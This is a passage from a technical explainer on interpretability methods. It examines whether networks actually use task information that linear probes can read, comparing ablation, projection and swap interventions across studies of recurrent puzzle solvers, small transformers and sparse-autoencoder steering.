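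A conflict test without retraining the probes gives different numbers. If every task comes with another task's template, the old probe on the other partition of the second code is always wrong. The gap is then 100 points if the old probe on the target partition relied on the task. If that probe relied on the template instead, it also fails, and the gap is zero even though the target partition holds the task.

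## Whether the network uses the task information that a probe finds

Even after a researcher removes every shortcut from the data, the downstream parts of the network may not use the label that a probe reads from the target partition.

In the simplest example, a later layer multiplies the code h by a fixed weight matrix V. Suppose the task is encoded along a direction u, and Vu = 0. Then V(h + cu) = Vh for every number c, so moving the code from one task's position to another's doesn't change the layer's output. A probe on h can still read the task perfectly, because it has its own weights.

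Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so a task label that an early layer wrote and a middle layer used stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. A probe on the last layer may therefore find a label that the network no longer uses.

### Three ways to edit a code

Most of the interventions described so far *zeroed* a partition, replaced it with its average, or *swapped* in the partition from another input (the *donor*). These edits change everything in the partition at once, including any information it holds besides the task.

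A narrower edit removes only what the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction, given by a vector ŵ of length one, the edit is

h ← h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

which subtracts the part of h that lies along ŵ. A probe for K tasks has K weight vectors. If P is the matrix that projects onto the space they span, the edit becomes

h ← h − Ph

and the probe then gives the same answer for every input.

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues based a test called *amnesic probing* on this edit. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's internal states, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until a linear probe could no longer read the property. Then they computed BERT's predictions from the edited states. In their experiments, how accurately a probe read a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt the predictions. The linear erasure described earlier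 removes the same kind of information in one step.

Removing any direction changes the code, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. In a code of 512 coordinates, a random direction carries on average 1/512 of the squared length of h, or about 0.2%. A probe's direction may carry far more, and removing it could do more harm simply because the edit is larger. A stricter control would remove other directions that carry as much of the code's variance as the probe's directions.

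### What removal can damage and what it can leave

Kumar, Tan and Sharma objected in 2022 that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that only correlate with the concept, even when other features of the code identify the concept perfectly. Removing the probe's directions can then damage the correlated features and still leave the concept in the code.

Both can happen in a code with two coordinates. Let one hold the task, c = ±1, and let the other hold a feature of the scene, m = ±1, such as whether a drawer is open. The two are equal in 90% of the examples. A penalty on large weights makes a probe spread its weight over correlated coordinates, so suppose it settles on the direction (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction leaves

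(c, m) − (0.8c + 0.6m)(0.8, 0.6) = (0.6c − 0.8m)(0.6, −0.8)

The second coordinate is now 0.64m − 0.48c, which equals 0.16m when c and m agree. A later layer that reads the drawer from this coordinate therefore gets about a sixth of its former signal in 90% of cases. The remaining number, 0.6c − 0.8m, has the opposite sign to c in 90% of examples and takes a different value for each of the four combinations of c and m, so a small-network probe can still recover the task exactly.

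If the network's output gets worse after this edit, the cause may be that the edit also removed information about the drawer. If the output stays the same, later layers may still be reading the task from what the edit left. Training a new probe after the edit detects any remaining task information, provided that the probe isn't limited to linear functions.

All three edits may also produce a code unlike any that the network computes from a real input. If a coordinate normally varies between 4 and 6, the later layers were never trained on a zero. Poor output after the coordinate is set to zero then shows that those layers use the coordinate, but not that they get the task from it. Swapping in a real state avoids impossible values, although the combination of partitions may still be new, as it was in the latent swaps of Bach and colleagues.

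### Sudoku, mazes and two recurrent states

Rodrigues and Kang used all three edits on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with one trained network for Sudoku and another for drawing a path through a maze. The network works in 16 rounds. In each round it updates its low-level state z_L four times and its high-level state z_H twice, by the rules

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x) and z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the encoded puzzle. The output layer reads only z_H.

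The first two rows of the table give the accuracy of linear probes after the last round. The other rows show by how many percentage points an edit changed the share of correct cells for Sudoku and of valid paths for Maze.

| Test | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku probe: is the digit repeated in its row? | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Maze probe: is the drawn path valid? | 95.7% | 92.1% |
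| Sudoku, state zeroed in every round | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Maze, state zeroed in every round | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Sudoku, state swapped in the fifth round | −60.6 | −2.3 |
| Maze, state swapped in the fifth round | −0.8 | −43.2 |

Some of the probes do little or no better than always guessing the most common label. The network draws a valid path in about 93% of mazes, so always answering "valid" would be as accurate as the probe on the low-level state. Probes for whether a Sudoku cell is correct reached 82.5% and 83.3%, but always answering "correct" would score about 82%, because the network fills that share of cells correctly. The digit in a cell is harder to guess because it has ten possible values, counting blanks. A probe read it from the low-level state with 63.6% accuracy in the first round and 90.9% in the last.

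Removing the probes' directions had almost no effect on the output, and no more than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a network need not rely on information that a probe can read. Their result supports only the narrower claim that the network relied little on the directions they removed, because they removed one direction per variable and the variables were readable along several. Sudoku probes trained with different random seeds had directions with an average cosine similarity of about 0.71. Removing one of two such directions leaves √(1 − 0.71²), or about 70%, of the length of the other. For some Maze variables the similarity was close to zero, so removing one direction would barely change the other. The network may have used the variables through the remaining directions, which is why amnesic probing repeats the removal.

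They also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Zeroing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and zeroing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They take the similar losses as evidence that the computation is spread across the state. But in one dictionary of 2,048 features, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, so a random 50 would contain about 44 that hardly matter. Both edits also replaced the real state with the dictionary's imperfect copy. The copying error alone could explain why the two losses are nearly equal. Running the network on the copy with no features removed would show how much of the loss this error causes.

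The swaps had much larger effects. On Sudoku, swapping in a donor's high-level state moved the output towards the donor's puzzle, and even overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits. When the swap came in the last round, the share of correct cells fell from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, so the network would score about 11% if it wrote out the donor's solution. Swapping in a donor's low-level state made little difference.

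The asymmetry reversed on Maze. A donor's low-level state lowered the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while a donor's high-level state had an effect only in the last round, where it lowered the rate by 26 points. The probe accuracies would not have predicted either asymmetry. But as with RoSeViT's controllers from the wrong task, the drops on Maze don't show that the network followed the donor.

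In the same network, however, zeroing the low-level state in any single round lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, probably because the network can rebuild that state from the high-level state and the puzzle. A donor's state supplies wrong information instead of none, and nothing marks it as wrong. Zeroing can therefore fail to show that the network uses a partition if the network can rebuild that partition's contents.

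Part of the damage from zeroing also seems to come from the edit itself. Zeroing the high-level state in every round lowered the Sudoku score by 19.3 points, but zeroing it only in the last round lowered it by 26.0. On Maze, the drops were 32.5 and 38.5 points. If the drop came only from missing information, zeroing the state more often couldn't make it smaller. A likely explanation is that zeroing only in the last round pairs a blank high-level state with a fully developed low-level one, a combination that never occurs when the network runs unedited.

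The study shows that a network can use the information in one state far more than in another, even when a probe can read it equally well from both, and that the state the network relies on can differ between tasks. It doesn't show where task identity is represented, because the probes read properties of a puzzle, such as repeated digits, and each network performed only one task.

### A task subspace that passes both tests

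Some networks do use the task information that a probe finds. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The task is to identify the die and predict the next roll. Three dice supplied 90% of the training sequences and many rarer dice the rest, so the researchers could compare the three frequent tasks with dice the network had never seen.

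They built a task subspace from the average states for the frequent tasks, as described at the start. The position of a state in this subspace closely followed the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to each die. To test use, they removed the subspace with

h ← h − γPh

where γ sets the strength of the edit. They then searched the directions perpendicular to it, using held-out data from the rarer tasks, for a second subspace on which the network relied for other dice, and removed that instead. They repeated this with two other kinds of source: Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and linear regression problems. The table shows how much of the benefit of seeing the earlier part of a sequence each removal destroyed.

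| Data | Task subspace removed: frequent tasks | Task subspace removed: new tasks | Second subspace removed: frequent tasks | Second subspace removed: new tasks | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

Removing one subspace harms the frequent tasks and largely spares the new ones, while removing the other does the reverse. General damage can't explain this pattern, called a *double dissociation*, because it would harm both kinds of task. The search for the second subspace favoured directions that matter for new tasks, so the large losses on those tasks are partly a result of selection. It is more informative that removing this subspace barely affected the frequent tasks.

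The objection about abnormal states still applies to the size of the losses. A loss of 211% means that the network predicted worse than if it had gained nothing from the earlier rolls, so the edit gave the later layers wrong information as well as removing useful information. For the second subspace, γ was above 1, which pushes the state past zero to the opposite side.

A different edit by Yan and colleagues is less open to this objection. They replaced the component in the task subspace with a chosen mixture of the three tasks, rather than removing it. The output moved close to the predictions for that mixture, and on Markov chains the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the wrong tasks to the corners of the same subspace, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. Both kinds of edit stayed in the same plane, so the larger divergence for the wrong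 assignments shows that the network's output depends on which position in the subspace stands for which task.

These are small networks trained on artificial data, and the dissociation disappears in the last layers. Yan and colleagues report similar geometry in large language models but no interventions.

### Does a task vector hold the task or the evidence for it?

A successful swap shows that a partition carries the information the network needs to select the task, but not in what form. The partition may encode the task identity itself (for example, chain 7) or the statistics from which a later layer computes it.

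Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested both possibilities. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains over ten symbols. When K is small enough, the network learns to identify which chain produced the sequence and to use that chain's probabilities. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second layer's attention block averages these codes over the sequence to produce the *task vector*. A final block combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

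For the swap, the researchers took the task vectors from one sequence, the donor, and put them into a run on another. They compared the resulting predictions with those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from the donor but continued from the other sequence's current symbol. In a network trained on 128 chains, the two sets of predictions matched closely, so the swap transferred the chain but not the current symbol. This comparison checked that the output followed the donor's chain, rather than only counting errors.

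They then trained two linear decoders on the task vector. One named the chain, and the other estimated how often each symbol followed each other symbol. Their losses aren't directly comparable, since the targets differ and one may be harder than the other. A vector built for either purpose will also contain much of what the other needs. Gibson and colleagues therefore rescaled each loss as

L̃ = (L_model − L_best) / (L_cross − L_best)

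L_model is the decoder's loss on the transformer's task vector. L_best, the baseline, is the loss when a simplified encoder and the decoder train together for that one purpose. L_cross is the loss of a decoder that uses vectors from the encoder trained for the opposite purpose. L̃ is 0 when the transformer's vector is as good as one made for the purpose, and 1 when it is no better than one made for the opposite purpose. If L_model were 0.5, L_best 0.2 and L_cross 1.2, L̃ would be 0.3.

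L̃ was above 1 for the statistics at every network width and number of chains that Gibson and colleagues tried, but below 1 for the chain's identity when the number of chains was small enough for the width. They conclude that the vector represents how probable each chain is, not the raw statistics. This conclusion doesn't extend to cases with too many chains for the width, where neither decoder beats its threshold. It also concerns only what a linear decoder can extract, and a nonlinear one might recover more of the statistics.

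Swapping a vector of statistics would also have transferred the chain, so the swap couldn't have settled this question. The decoders couldn't have shown that the network uses the vector.

### Identifiers that enter with the input

Some puzzle-solving networks receive task identity as a separate input, which makes it easy to intervene on. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, receives only the grid it has to transform and a learned vector that identifies the ARC puzzle, without the demonstrations. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the puzzle identifier and left everything else unchanged. The model solved 40.00% of 400 puzzles with the right identifier and none with a blank or random one.

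The identifier is clearly necessary, but a result of zero is unsurprising. A single grid doesn't define the rule, so the model can't reliably produce the right output without the identifier.

The test also doesn't show where in the network task identity is held. The identifier is an input, like the instruction in JEPA Dots, so the effect of changing it could pass through any part of the code. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a stored program, but they note that no probing of the internal states supports this. The model already solves 38.25% of puzzles after the first of its recursive steps. Replacing the identifier only from the second step onwards would show whether the recurrent state already carried the task information by then.

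A network can have a dedicated place for task information without using that information. Vision ARC, another puzzle solver, also has a vector for each task. For a new puzzle, the standard procedure trains this vector together with the network's 18 million weights. In preliminary experiments, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that fixing the vector at random numbers or zeros hardly reduced performance. The weights could learn the rule instead, as RoSeViT's weights seem to have done when it was trained further on unseen puzzles.

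They then froze the weights and trained only the vector. A linear probe fitted to vectors from the original training identified, with 100% accuracy, which of 15 known rules a new puzzle followed. The same probe was 11.3% accurate on vectors from the standard procedure, where chance was 6.7%. Refitting the probe on vectors from the standard procedure raised its accuracy to 39.2%. Those vectors therefore held some readable information about the rule, even though the standard procedure lets the network do without it.

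Training the vector alone solved 17% of ARC's test puzzles. The design provides strong evidence that the network used the task information in the vector. The weights are the same for every puzzle, so whatever the network learned from a puzzle's demonstrations had to reach the output through the vector. Deliège and colleagues got better overall performance by training the weights afterwards, but that information could then also reach the output through the weights.

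### Features that look separate but have shared effects

A partition that controls the task can also control other things. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Isolation to Entanglement* how easily probing can fail to reveal this. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used sparse autoencoders to turn the models' states into features. The features were well separated according to the usual correlational measures. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

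For each concept the researchers picked the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured the change in every concept with probes on the last layer. They added back the part of the state that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so copying errors couldn't distort the result. Their selectivity score (not Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name) is

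selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|

The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts correlated in the training sentences. In one setting it was 0.29, which means the unrelated concepts together moved more than three times as far as the target. Some individual features did much better, scoring above 1.

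Interaction between features doesn't explain this. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with at least 98% of the variance explained. A linear example shows how effects can add and still reach unrelated concepts. If steering feature i adds a·dᵢ to the code h, and vⱼ·h is the score for concept j, the score changes by a(vⱼ·dᵢ). The effects of two features add up even if each strongly affects concepts unrelated to it. Similarly, two partitions can lie in perpendicular directions and never interact, while an edit to one still changes behavior that the designer assigned to the other.

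Mueller and colleagues steered far beyond the normal range, which may have increased the side effects. They also measured the changes with probes instead of the models' text, so some affected concepts might never have shown up in the output. Even so, anyone who edits a target partition should check whether the scene, route or speed changes along with the task.

### Combining a probe with a swap

The strongest evidence for localised use comes from letting the probe decide what to swap. Let h be the target partition in a run of one task and h′ the same partition in a run of another. With P projecting onto the probe's directions, the edit

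h ← h − Ph + Ph′

exchanges only what the probe reads. If the output switches to the donor's task, the network uses task information along those directions. The new component comes from a real run, so it stays in its usual range, and a swap between two runs of the same task shows how much harm the cutting and pasting does by itself. If the output doesn't switch but swapping the whole partition makes it switch, the network uses task information in the partition that the probe's directions don't capture.

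The network may also use the other partition, from which a probe in the earlier example identified which of ten tasks was being performed with 31% accuracy. Suppose the researcher runs the earlier swap test, pairing partitions from runs of different tasks, and the network performs the target partition's task 94% of the time. The target partition then decides the task when the two disagree, but the network may still rely on the other partition when the target partition doesn't indicate a task. To test this, the researcher can replace the target partition with its average over all tasks. If the network now performs the right task 10% of the time, which is chance, it gets no measurable help from the task information in the other partition. If it succeeds 30% of the time, it is using that information, and the claim of localised use fails.

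In a transformer, the claim also holds only for the layer where the researcher made the edit. Attention can copy the donor's task from the target partition into the other one a layer later, and the network may use that copy. Repeating the swap at each layer shows where the network starts using the other partition instead.

A probe can still refute strict localisation without an intervention, as it did for RoSeViT. Good evidence that a partition contains no task information is also evidence that the network doesn't use task information from that partition.

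For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses the label. If a code must not reveal which robot produced it, a readable label is a failure even if the network doesn't use it. An engineer who wants to monitor which task a robot is performing also needs only a label that a probe can read reliably. But if the network doesn't use the label, further training could change or erase it without affecting the robot's behavior, so the engineer would have to test the probe again after every update.
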